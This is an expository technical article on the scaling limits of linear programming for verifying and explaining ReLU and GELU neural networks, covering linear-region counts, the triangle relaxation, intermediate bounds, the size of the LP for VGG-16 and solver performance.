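# Scaling Limits of Linear Programming for Verifying and Explaining Neural Networks

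## Neural networks as piecewise-linear functions, and what a linear program is

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained network does on every input in a given set. Testing cannot do this because it checks only a sample. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the input space is effectively infinite, and that a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on untested inputs. Linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints, is one of the main tools for such proofs. It suits many networks because they are piecewise linear, which means they consist of flat pieces joined at their edges, and the network is a linear function on each piece. The number of pieces can be very large, which makes verification difficult.

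Some researchers also hope to use the same equations to explain what the parts of a network do. This task is harder to define than verification.

### Networks and activation functions

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant. The result is its pre-activation, a = w·h + b, where h is the list of those outputs, w is the list of weights and b is the constant, called the bias. The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, called the activation function, and outputs its activation, z = σ(a). Training sets the weights and biases, which stay constant during verification.

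The nonlinear step makes depth useful. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) shows that without it, the whole stack of layers reduces to a single affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The paper describes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the most common activation function. ReLU is max(0, a), where a is the neuron's pre-activation. A ReLU neuron is on when its pre-activation is positive, and outputs that value unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The graph of ReLU is two straight lines with a bend at zero.

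GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, is a smooth alternative to ReLU defined by GELU(a) = a·Φ(a), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most a. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) motivates the formula as the average output of a random gate that multiplies the input by 1 with probability Φ(a) and by 0 otherwise. For large inputs, GELU is close to ReLU. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) shows that the gap for positive a is at most e^(−a²/2)/√(2π), which is less than 0.005 at a = 3. The two differ visibly near zero, where GELU(1) is about 0.84 while ReLU gives 1, and GELU(−1) is about −0.16 while ReLU gives 0.

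GELU is widely used, as *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) notes, but a GELU network has no linear pieces. A linear program can still enclose the curve between straight lines, but exact results about linear pieces apply only to networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear activations. Even the general framework of Liu and colleagues assumes that activation functions never decrease, whereas GELU falls to about −0.17 before it rises.

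### Linear programs and polytopes

A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function c·x over all x that satisfy a finite list of linear equations and inequalities, usually written as Ax ≤ b. Each inequality restricts x to one side of a flat boundary. If the set of points satisfying all the constraints is bounded, it is called a polytope, which is a polygon in two dimensions, a flat-sided solid in three, and the analogous shape in higher dimensions. A set that may be unbounded is usually called a polyhedron. If the polytope is not empty, a linear function reaches its maximum over it at a corner, and if several corners share the maximum, so do all the points between them. The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig devised in the 1940s, searches for the maximum by moving from corner to corner. LPs are easy compared with the problems that follow. *Introduction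 to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the solving time as polynomial in the number of variables and constraints, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of them.

The weighted sums in a network are linear equations, so an LP can include them directly. It cannot do the same with ReLU, z = max(0, a), because the function bends at a = 0. One option is to fix each neuron as on or off in advance, which leaves the linear equation z = a or z = 0. The other is to replace ReLU with a relaxation, a looser set of linear inequalities that also allows some values the network cannot produce.

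### A network with four linear regions

An example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. It has two hidden neurons, z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and its output is z1 + z2.

An input's activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off. Two neurons allow four patterns, and all four occur in this network. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Each region here is a triangle with one corner at the origin, and the four triangles fill the square of allowed inputs.

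| z1, z2 | Inequalities (besides −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1) | Corners | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2·x1 | 2 |
| on, off | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off, on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off, off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

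The output column is computed using a method that Huchette and colleagues give for networks of any depth. The method inserts a diagonal matrix after each layer's weight matrix, with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off, then multiplies all the matrices together. Here the hidden weights are the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output adds the values of the neurons that are on. When both neurons are on, the rows add up to (2, 0), which is the function 2·x1. When the second neuron is off, its row becomes zero, leaving (1, 1).

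Neighbouring triangles share an edge, where one pre-activation is zero, so the inequalities in the table include equality on both sides. Because the network is continuous, the two formulas agree along that edge. For example, 2·x1 and x1 + x2 are equal where x1 = x2.

Two regions can also have the same formula. If the output were z1 alone, there would still be four activation patterns but only two functions, x1 + x2 and 0. Huchette and colleagues count such regions separately because the pattern of active neurons is easier to work with than the function.

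Solving one LP per triangle and keeping the largest result gives the maximum output over the whole square, which is 2. Each LP has six inequalities, two for the neurons and four for the square. An exact answer takes at most four LPs, one per region, though three are enough because the output is zero everywhere in the last triangle. In larger networks, the number of inequalities per region grows linearly with the number of neurons, while the number of regions can grow exponentially. The computation needed for an exact answer then depends on how many regions a verifier can rule out without examining them individually.

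### Verification queries

A verification query consists of a set X of inputs, a network f, and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The property holds if f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. A single input in X whose output falls outside Y, called a counterexample, refutes the property. Albarghouthi calls the conditions on inputs and outputs the precondition and the postcondition, terms taken from program verification. The field's annual competition adds a time limit to the query. Its specifications describe counterexamples, as *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains, so a tool proves the property by showing that no input satisfies the specification.

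Local robustness, the most studied property, means that the network gives every input within a stated distance ε of a given input x0 the same classification as x0. X is the set of inputs within ε of x0. A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score, so Y is the set of score lists in which the original class i scores higher than every other class j. Albarghouthi's example is an image of a handwritten 7 in which each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by up to 0.2. This measures distance by the largest change to any coordinate, which makes X a box, and a box is a polytope. Euclidean distance makes X a ball, which no finite list of linear inequalities can describe exactly in more than one dimension.

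We can answer the query by finding, for each rival class j, the largest value of y_j − y_i over X, where y_j and y_i are the scores of classes j and i. If all these maxima are negative, class i has the highest score throughout X and the network is robust at x0. If any maximum is zero or more, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

The two-neuron network has only one output, so we classify an output of at most 1 as "low" and anything higher as "high". The input (0.2, 0.1) gives 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is low. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.2, the largest possible output is 0.8, at x1 = 0.4, so the classification is robust. If each can change by up to 0.4, x1 can reach 0.6, and (0.6, 0.1) is a counterexample because its output is 1.2. The classification is robust to changes of up to exactly 0.3 in each coordinate.

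### Sound and complete verifiers

Verifiers often compute only an upper bound on the maximum, because a bound takes less computation. Consider the smaller box again, where x1 runs from 0 to 0.4 and x2 from −0.1 to 0.3. Taken separately, z1 is at most 0.7 and z2 at most 0.5, so their sum is at most 1.2. The real maximum is only 0.8, because z1 peaks at x2 = 0.3 and z2 at x2 = −0.1, and no single input has both values. A bound below 1 would have proved that the sum stays below the threshold of 1, but a bound of 1.2 doesn't settle whether it does. Albarghouthi calls this a one-sided check.

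A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. Soundness alone is of little use, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Bounding the neurons one at a time is sound but incomplete. Solving an LP for every region is sound, and it is also complete because the number of regions is finite.

Definitions of soundness vary a little. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples. Liu and colleagues instead treat a false alarm as a failure of completeness. Their convention seems more useful for safety because it separates false alarms, which waste effort, from false certificates, which can hurt someone.

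All of this assumes exact real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Urban and Miné (2021) warn in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that complete methods typically guarantee nothing about the rounded computation. The problem also affected judging at the 2026 competition, where Ladner and colleagues reran each claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment and allowed no tolerance on the input. If the output met the violation condition only to within 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not let that result overturn another tool's proof.

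### Where the methods came from

Polyhedral methods for neural networks came from program analysis and optimisation. In the late 1970s, Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed abstract interpretation, in which an analyser computes with a simple set that is guaranteed to contain every value a program's variables can take. Cousot and Halbwachs used polyhedra as those sets in 1978. In optimisation, Leonid Kantorovich in the Soviet Union and Dantzig in the United States developed linear programming for planning problems, and later researchers added integer variables, which can represent a choice such as on or off. Urban and Miné credit the first formal verification method for neural networks to Pulina and Tacchella, who had to replace smooth activation functions with straight segments and tried the method on a network with three hidden neurons. ReLU made that replacement unnecessary. Katz and colleagues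 built Reluplex, a tool that extends the simplex algorithm to handle ReLU directly, and applied it to prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Gehr and colleagues applied abstract interpretation to neural networks in 2018, and a year later Singh and colleagues limited the number of inequalities in the polyhedra to keep the analysis manageable.

### Verifying a behaviour and explaining it

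A verifier can only prove a property that someone has written down. Albarghouthi observes that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, which is why people train networks for such tasks. So verifiers prove partial properties, like robustness. An explanation instead describes what the parts of the network respond to and how those responses combine into the output.

In the triangle where both neurons are on, the output is 2·x1. This formula completely describes the network's behaviour there, but it doesn't show what either neuron computes. Both neurons depend on x2, one adding it and the other subtracting it, so the two contributions cancel. Someone who looked at only one neuron would wrongly conclude that x2 affects the output. Neurons in trained networks are often even harder to interpret, because many respond strongly to several unrelated things.

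The same optimisation can be applied to a neuron by changing the objective. Urban and Miné describe how Fischetti and Jo searched for inputs that maximise the activation of hidden neurons. For z1 in the small network, the best input is (1, 1), with an activation of 2. This result is exact but explains little, because it does not show that z1 depends only on the sum of the two inputs, so that (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all produce the same activation.

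*Applying Data Collection Prioritization to Interpreting Neural Networks Using Polyhedral Abstract Domains* (Khalfin, 2025), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, proposes a broader use. Khalfin would treat all the activations a network could produce as one polytope, add constraints, and measure how much the polytope shrinks, as a guide to what the network's internal values can be. In his worked example, he uses partial flight data to infer the whereabouts of airline passengers. The slides include no experiment on neural networks.

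## How many linear regions a network has

Solving one LP per linear region was enough for the two-neuron network, which needed at most four LPs. The method fails in general because even networks far too small to be useful can have more regions than any computer could process. How fast the number of regions grows depends on the number of neurons, their arrangement in layers and, above all, the number of inputs.

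### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches between on and off where its pre-activation w·x + b is zero. With two inputs this boundary is a line, with three it is a plane, and in general it is a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the input space. The hyperplanes divide the input space into the linear regions.

Let R(n, d) be the largest number of pieces that n hyperplanes can make of a d-dimensional space. Suppose n − 1 hyperplanes are in place and we add another. The new hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the old ones cut it into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each of those pieces splits one existing region in two, so

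R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

With no hyperplanes there is one region, and a space of zero dimensions is a single point that nothing can split, so R(0, d) = R(n, 0) = 1. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from n. Since C(n, i) = C(n − 1, i) + C(n − 1, i − 1), the solution is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) takes this count from a 1975 result by Zaslavsky. The hyperplanes reach the maximum exactly when they are in general position. For lines in a plane, this means that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. Randomly chosen weights and biases almost always put the hyperplanes in general position.

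Ten neurons with two inputs give at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions. Ten neurons have 2^10 = 1,024 possible on/off patterns, so at least 968 of them never occur.

This restriction disappears once d is at least n, because the sum then includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^n. All 2^n patterns occur if, for example, the pre-activation of each neuron i is the coordinate x_i, since the signs of the coordinates can be chosen independently. A layer of 100 neurons that reads a 784-pixel image can therefore have 2^100 regions, about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer solving a billion LPs per second would need about 40 trillion years to solve one for each region.

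### What depth adds

*On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) first showed that networks with many layers can have far more regions than this formula allows for the same number of neurons. Montúfar and colleagues strengthened the result with a construction that folds the input space.

For an input x between 0 and 3, three neurons can be combined to compute ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2). As x increases, this value rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again. Three separate stretches of the input therefore send the same values to the next layer, which processes them identically. If a neuron in that layer switches on when the value reaches 0.3, it switches on or off at three places in the original input. With another folding layer of three neurons before it, it would switch at nine places.

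With d inputs and layers of n neurons, where n is at least d, the construction divides each layer into d groups, one per coordinate. Each group folds its coordinate ⌊n/d⌋ times, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so each layer multiplies the number of identical cells by ⌊n/d⌋^d. The last hidden layer then cuts every cell with n hyperplanes in general position. For L hidden layers, the maximum number of regions is therefore at least

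⌊n/d⌋^(d(L − 1)) · [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d)].

For a fixed number of inputs, this grows exponentially with depth and only polynomially with width.

A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N linear regions. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) derived a tighter bound in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. Their bound is the sum of the products C(n_1, j_1) · … · C(n_L, j_L), where n_l is the width of layer l and each j_l runs from 0 to the smallest of the input dimension d, n_l and the values n_k − j_k for all earlier layers k. The range of j_l is limited because neurons that are off output only zeros. If j_k neurons in layer k are off, that layer's outputs vary in at most n_k − j_k dimensions, and later layers cannot restore the lost ones.

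The table applies these formulas to networks with two inputs.

| Hidden layers | On/off patterns | Maximum number of regions |
|---|---|---|
| one of 10 | 1,024 | 56 |
| one of 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 |
| two of 10 | 1,048,576 | between 1,400 and 3,136 |
| one of 30 | about 1.07 billion | 466 |
| three of 10 | about 1.07 billion | between 35,000 and 175,616 |

The advantage of depth disappears when there are many inputs. Serra and colleagues proved that when there are at least as many inputs as hidden neurons, a single layer can have more regions than the same neurons spread evenly over several layers. For example, with four inputs, four neurons in one layer can produce all 16 patterns. If they are split into two layers of two, the second layer can produce four patterns when both first-layer neurons are on. In each of the two cases where only one is on, the second layer receives a single varying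 number, which its two thresholds divide into at most three intervals. When both are off, it receives a constant and has one pattern. The total is at most 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11. Small image classifiers often have more inputs than neurons, so depth is not the main reason they have so many regions.

### How many regions typical networks have

Deep networks, unlike those with one hidden layer, need carefully chosen weights to come close to these maxima. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that, with the random weights a network has before training, the average number of regions along a line segment is roughly proportional to the number of neurons multiplied by the segment's length. Depth does not multiply the count, because a neuron adds many boundaries only if its pre-activation crosses zero repeatedly. That requires either very steep changes or closely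 coordinated weights, as in the folding construction, and both are rare when weights are random.

One of their demonstrations used a sawtooth function with 2^n teeth, which a network with 3n + 4 neurons can produce. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases destroyed most of the teeth. Montúfar and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They noted that a sufficiently small change to the weights never reduces the number of regions, so the probability of getting a network with very many regions is above zero, though they conceded that it may be very small. The two results are compatible, and the average number of regions is more relevant to someone verifying an ordinary trained network.

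In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick extended the result to any number of inputs. For a sufficiently large cube of inputs, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(T·N)^d / d! if N is at least d, and 2^N if N is at most d.

T depends on how steeply the neurons' pre-activations change with the input and on how tightly the biases cluster. Before training, in a network with layers of equal width, depth affects the bound on steepness only through the ratio of depth to width. The theorem also covers the correlated weights that training produces, but nothing guarantees that T stays small during training, so the evidence that it is small in trained networks comes from experiments.

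Those experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. In the first paper, Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image, using 100 lines in each of six training runs. The count began very close to the number of neurons, fell slightly early in training and then recovered, staying near its starting value throughout. The trained networks classified 95 to 98% of test images correctly. Hanin and Rolnick also counted every region in a square through three training images for a network with three layers of 64 neurons, and found on the order of 192², or about 37,000.

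The second paper tracked the number of regions in planes through the origin and two training images over 20 passes through the data. The count started near N²/2 and changed little. For three layers of 20 neurons, that is about 1,800 regions. The folding construction shows that some choice of weights would give the same architecture at least 2,110,000 regions in a plane. The count also stayed close to its initial value when the network was trained on corrupted or random data, where extra regions ought to help it memorise its examples.

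This is reassuring for a network with two inputs, but the experiments counted regions only on lines and planes, and a verifier has to cover the full input space. The bound's exponent is the dimension d of the space being covered, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the bound by 2^d, which is 4 for a plane and about 10^236 for a 784-pixel image. The 192-neuron network has fewer neurons than inputs, so the theorem's bound for the full space is 2^192, about 6 × 10^57, which is simply the number of possible activation patterns. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about image recognition, where inputs often have at least 1,000 dimensions and polynomial growth still produces enormous numbers.

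A robustness query covers only a small box around one input, but a box that allows each coordinate to change by 0.2 will usually still contain pieces of several regions, and in 784 dimensions possibly a great many. Hanin and Rolnick also measured the distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest region boundary, and found that the average stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. For 192 neurons, that is between 0.002 and 0.008, much less than 0.2.

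Complete counts in the full input space exist for very small networks. Serra and colleagues trained MNIST networks with 22 hidden neurons in two layers, ten for each split of the neurons between the layers, and counted every region with pixel values between 0 and 1. They used an integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, here one on/off variable per neuron. The median counting time for networks with 19 neurons in the first layer and 3 in the second was about 450,000 times the median for networks with 1 and 21. A narrow first layer leaves later layers little to divide, and this bottleneck appeared in both the measured counts and the bounds.

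A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting regions is computationally hard, using arguments related to those showing that verification is hard. A verifier may still succeed when counting regions is infeasible, because one bound can rule out many activation patterns at once.

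### The inequalities of a single region

Describing the region around one given input is far easier. *Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser, 2022) sets out the procedure. We run the input through the network and record which neurons are on. With that pattern fixed, every pre-activation is an affine function of the input, and we find its formula by multiplying the matrices, as we did for the four triangles. Each neuron contributes one inequality, which requires its function to be at least zero if the neuron is on and at most zero if it is off. A network with N hidden neurons therefore gives N inequalities, whatever its depth, plus two for each input coordinate that has a lower and an upper limit.

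Suppose we add a second layer to the two-neuron network, with the single neuron z3 = ReLU(z1 + z2 − 1). In the triangle where z1 and z2 are both on, its pre-activation is 2·x1 − 1. The region where all three neurons are on therefore satisfies

x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0, 2·x1 − 1 ≥ 0,

together with the four limits on the inputs. In the triangle where z1 and z2 are both off, the pre-activation of z3 is the constant −1. Its inequality, −1 ≤ 0, is always true and excludes nothing.

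An inequality is redundant if dropping it doesn't enlarge the region. Constant inequalities are easy to spot, but most need a test. To check a·x ≤ b, we remove it and maximise a·x subject to the rest. If the maximum is still at most b, the inequality is redundant. In the region where all three neurons are on, removing x2 ≤ 1 and maximising x2 gives 1, because x2 cannot exceed x1 and x1 cannot exceed 1. The lower limits on x1 and x2 are redundant too, leaving four of the seven inequalities. We have to keep x1 ≤ 1, because x1 could grow without limit if we removed it.

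The full test takes one LP per inequality. Each region of a network with 1,000 hidden neurons and 784 bounded inputs has 1,000 + 2 × 784 = 2,568 inequalities, so finding its shortest description takes up to 2,568 LPs. A verifier that only computes the largest output on the region can skip this test, since redundant inequalities don't change the answer.

Removing the redundant inequalities helps an algorithm move from region to region, because each one that remains marks a wall with a neighbouring region on the other side. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* lists algorithms by Vincent and Schwager and by Gaines and Bi that start from one region and visit its neighbours in turn. Balestriero and LeCun list the regions recursively, using hyperplane arrangements. Any method that outputs the complete list must take at least as many steps as there are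 regions.

Ponomarchuk and colleagues tested how well describing a single region scales, using fully connected networks with random weights. They computed regions and checked whether each was bounded. One series of tests used 1,074 neurons and varied the number of inputs, and another used 1,024 inputs and varied the number of neurons. The check takes some linear algebra and at most one LP. It needs no LP when the network has fewer neurons than inputs, because there are too few inequalities to bound a region. Rounding errors made the basic interior-point solver in SciPy, a Python library, fail on some of these LPs, while the HiGHS solver succeeded. Duplicate inequalities could also produce wrong results, so the researchers had to remove them first.

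These networks had roughly fifty times as many neurons as the ones whose regions Serra and colleagues counted completely. The thesis *Cracking open the black box* goes further by using information about the regions without writing them out. According to its abstract, this saved enough computation and memory to analyse state-of-the-art networks, whereas much related work had been limited to toy models.

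## How the linear program grows with the network

A verifier can solve a single linear program that covers every activation pattern in the input set, instead of checking the linear regions one by one. The program is a relaxation, so it gives only a bound on the true maximum, but its size depends on the number of neurons and connections rather than the number of regions. The MNIST network with three layers of 64 neurons has up to 2^192 activation patterns, but its program needs fewer than 800 constraints besides the limits on the inputs. Large networks are still difficult, partly because a program for millions of neurons is hard to store and the verifier may have to solve millions of other programs before it can build the final one.

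### The triangle relaxation

Suppose we know that a ReLU neuron's pre-activation a lies between l and u for every input in the set. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and z = a. If u is at most 0, it is always off and z = 0. Either way the neuron is stable, and one equation describes it exactly. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, because these bounds allow it to be on or off.

For an unstable neuron, the graph of ReLU consists of two segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (u, u). The points that satisfy a linear program always form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. The smallest convex set around the two segments is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two of its sides lie on the lines z = 0 and z = a. The third joins (l, 0) to (u, u) and has slope u/(u − l). The triangle is therefore

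z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

This is the triangle relaxation, also commonly called the Planet relaxation after a verifier that Ehlers published in 2017. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) uses the second name.

In the two-neuron network, let x1 run from 0 to 0.4 and x2 from −0.1 to 0.3. The pre-activation x1 + x2 lies between −0.1 and 0.7, and x1 − x2 lies between −0.3 and 0.5, so both neurons are unstable. Their upper sides are

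z1 ≤ 0.875·(x1 + x2 + 0.1) and z2 ≤ 0.625·(x1 − x2 + 0.3).

Adding them gives z1 + z2 ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.275, which is at most 0.95 on this box. This bound proves the output stays below the threshold of 1, which the earlier bound of 1.2 did not. It is still 0.15 above the true maximum of 0.8.

### Envelopes for GELU

A curved activation function needs a lower and an upper line that enclose it between l and u. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple way to find them. For an activation function f and any slope m, the largest value of f(a) − m·a over the interval is the intercept of a valid upper line, and the smallest is the intercept of a valid lower line. Some slopes give tighter output bounds than others.

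For GELU between −1 and 1, take m = 0.5. The difference is a·(Φ(a) − 0.5), which is 0 at a = 0 and rises to about 0.341 at both ends. The envelope is therefore

0.5·a ≤ z ≤ 0.5·a + 0.341.

A GELU neuron adds two inequalities, while an unstable ReLU neuron adds three. However, GELU is curved everywhere, so a GELU neuron is never stable in the way a ReLU neuron can be. Both inequalities are still necessary far from zero, where their lines nearly coincide.

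### Counting the constraints

A fully connected layer with p inputs and q neurons adds q equations of the form a = w·h + b, plus at most three inequalities per neuron. The number of constraints therefore grows linearly with the number of neurons. But the equations contain p·q weights, each of which is an entry in the constraint matrix. Doubling the width of every hidden layer doubles the number of constraints for those layers and quadruples the number of weights between them.

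A small GELU network illustrates the size of the full linear program. The network reads a handwritten digit shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, passes it through two hidden layers of three neurons each, and outputs ten scores.

| Part | Variables | Equations | Envelope inequalities | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 inputs | 49 | – | – | – |
| First hidden layer | 6 | 3 | 6 | 147 |
| Second hidden layer | 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
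| Output scores | 10 | 10 | – | 30 |
| Total | 71 | 16 | 12 | 186 |

Each hidden neuron has two variables, a and z, while an output score has only one because no activation function follows it. The inputs have 49 two-sided limits. Each neuron in every hidden layer has two envelope inequalities. It is easy to count only 6 of these by including just one layer of three neurons.

At the original MNIST resolution of 28 × 28 pixels, the same network would have 806 variables and 2,391 weights. It would still have 16 equations and 12 envelopes, because the number of neurons would be the same.

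### The program for VGG-16

VGG-16, an image classifier that Oxford researchers published in 2014, has 138 million parameters and about 13.6 million ReLU neurons. It has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Huchette and colleagues explain that in a convolutional network, a neuron reads only a small patch of the previous layer, and neurons at different positions share the same weights. The network needs to store each shared weight only once, but a linear program written as a matrix has to repeat it in the equation of every neuron that uses it.

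| VGG-16 layers | ReLU neurons | Parameters | Weight entries in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutional, 224 × 224 × 64 | 6,422,528 | 38,720 | 1.94 billion |
| 2 convolutional, 112 × 112 × 128 | 3,211,264 | 221,440 | 2.77 billion |
| 3 convolutional, 56 × 56 × 256 | 2,408,448 | 1,475,328 | 4.62 billion |
| 3 convolutional, 28 × 28 × 512 | 1,204,224 | 5,899,776 | 4.62 billion |
| 3 convolutional, 14 × 14 × 512 | 301,056 | 7,079,424 | 1.39 billion |
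| 3 fully connected | 8,192 | 123,642,856 | 0.12 billion |
| Total | 13,555,712 | 138,357,544 | 15.5 billion |

About 3% of these entries multiply the zeros that pad the edges of the image, which leaves about 15 billion, more than 100 times the number of parameters. The second layer alone contributes 1.85 billion entries because it uses each of its 36,864 weights at 50,176 positions. The fully connected layers hold 89% of the parameters but contribute less than 1% of the entries.

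If every neuron is unstable, the triangles add 41 million inequalities to the 13.6 million equations. VGG-16 also has 1.5 million pooling outputs, each of which is the largest of four values and needs at least five more inequalities. At 12 bytes per entry, 8 for the number and 4 for its position, the weights take up about 180 gigabytes before the solver starts.

### Intermediate bounds

We can't write down a neuron's triangle until we know its limits l and u, called the intermediate bounds. For the first hidden layer, simple arithmetic gives them exactly. If the input box has centre c and half-widths ε, then w·x + b ranges from l = w·c + b − Σ|w_i|·ε_i to u = w·c + b + Σ|w_i|·ε_i.

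Later layers are harder to bound because their inputs depend on each other. The same arithmetic ignores this dependence, so its intervals quickly become too wide. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) sets out the alternative, which is to work from input to output and solve two linear programs per neuron, one to minimise its pre-activation and one to maximise it. Each program contains the relaxed constraints of all the earlier layers.

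The extra work can show that a neuron is always off. Earlier we added z3 = ReLU(z1 + z2 − 1) to the two-neuron network. On the box where we computed the bound of 0.95, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 on z3's pre-activation, which leaves z3 unstable. The linear program lowers that bound to 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so z3 is always off on this box and its triangle becomes the equation z3 = 0.

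*ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) gives the number of linear programs in the full procedure as 2N for a network with N hidden neurons. The number is lower if arithmetic replaces the programs for the first layer. Doubling the depth doubles the number of programs and roughly doubles their average size. The total work therefore grows fourfold if solving time is proportional to size, and sixteenfold if it is proportional to the cube of size. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) reports that the procedure scales badly for deep and large networks.

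VGG-16 has 10.3 million hidden neurons after the first layer, which require 20.7 million linear programs. Solving them one after another would take 240 days at one second each. The programs for early layers are small, since a neuron in the second layer depends on only a 5 × 5 patch of pixels. But the 8,192 fully connected hidden neurons need 16,384 programs that each include all 13 convolutional layers, and these would take far longer than one second each.

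*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) points out that running the programs in parallel helps only within a layer, because each layer's bounds depend on those of the layer before. It also notes that verifiers may use a looser relaxation for the intermediate bounds than for the final answer. A quick first pass also helps, because if it shows that a ReLU neuron is stable, tighter bounds on that neuron would not change the program.

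Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) write in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing verifiers that split a query into many subproblems usually compute the intermediate bounds once, instead of for each subproblem, because hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, they report that recomputing the bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem, even with bound propagation, which avoids LP solvers.

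### Solving the programs

The simplex algorithm usually reaches the best corner in a manageable number of moves, but in the worst case it needs exponentially many. Klee and Minty showed in 1972 that the standard version can visit all 2^d corners of a distorted d-dimensional cube.

Simplex suits intermediate bounds because the linear programs for neurons in the same layer share constraints and differ only in the objective. The solver can therefore start each program from the corner that solved the previous one. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* describes such warm starts for output bounds. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) solved triangle-relaxation programs at each neuron with the commercial solver Gurobi and found that a variant called dual simplex was faster in practice.

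Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, move through the interior of the polytope. In theory, the number of steps grows with the square root of the number of inequalities and the logarithm of the required accuracy, but in practice a few dozen steps are often enough. Each step solves a system of linear equations, and the work can grow with the cube of the number of constraints. Solvers rely on most entries in the system being zero. If the system for VGG-16's 13.6 million equations filled with nonzero entries, storing it would take about 1.5 petabytes.

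First-order methods avoid solving such systems and only multiply the constraint matrix and its transpose by vectors. The work per step is proportional to the number of nonzero entries, but the number of steps can reach many thousands, and in the basic guarantee it grows in inverse proportion to the permitted error. These multiplications run well on graphics processors (GPUs). *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that classical solvers mostly run on ordinary processors because their sparse linear algebra is hard to speed up on a GPU. For image networks, first-order methods can also apply the convolution directly, without storing the repeated weights.

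Results on general benchmarks favour the newer methods on average. *H-PDLP* (2026) gives these results for 49 large linear programs without an added simplification step:

| Solver | Programs solved | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi primal simplex | 35 | 1,434 |
| Gurobi dual simplex | 39 | 747 |
| Gurobi barrier | 42 | 91 |
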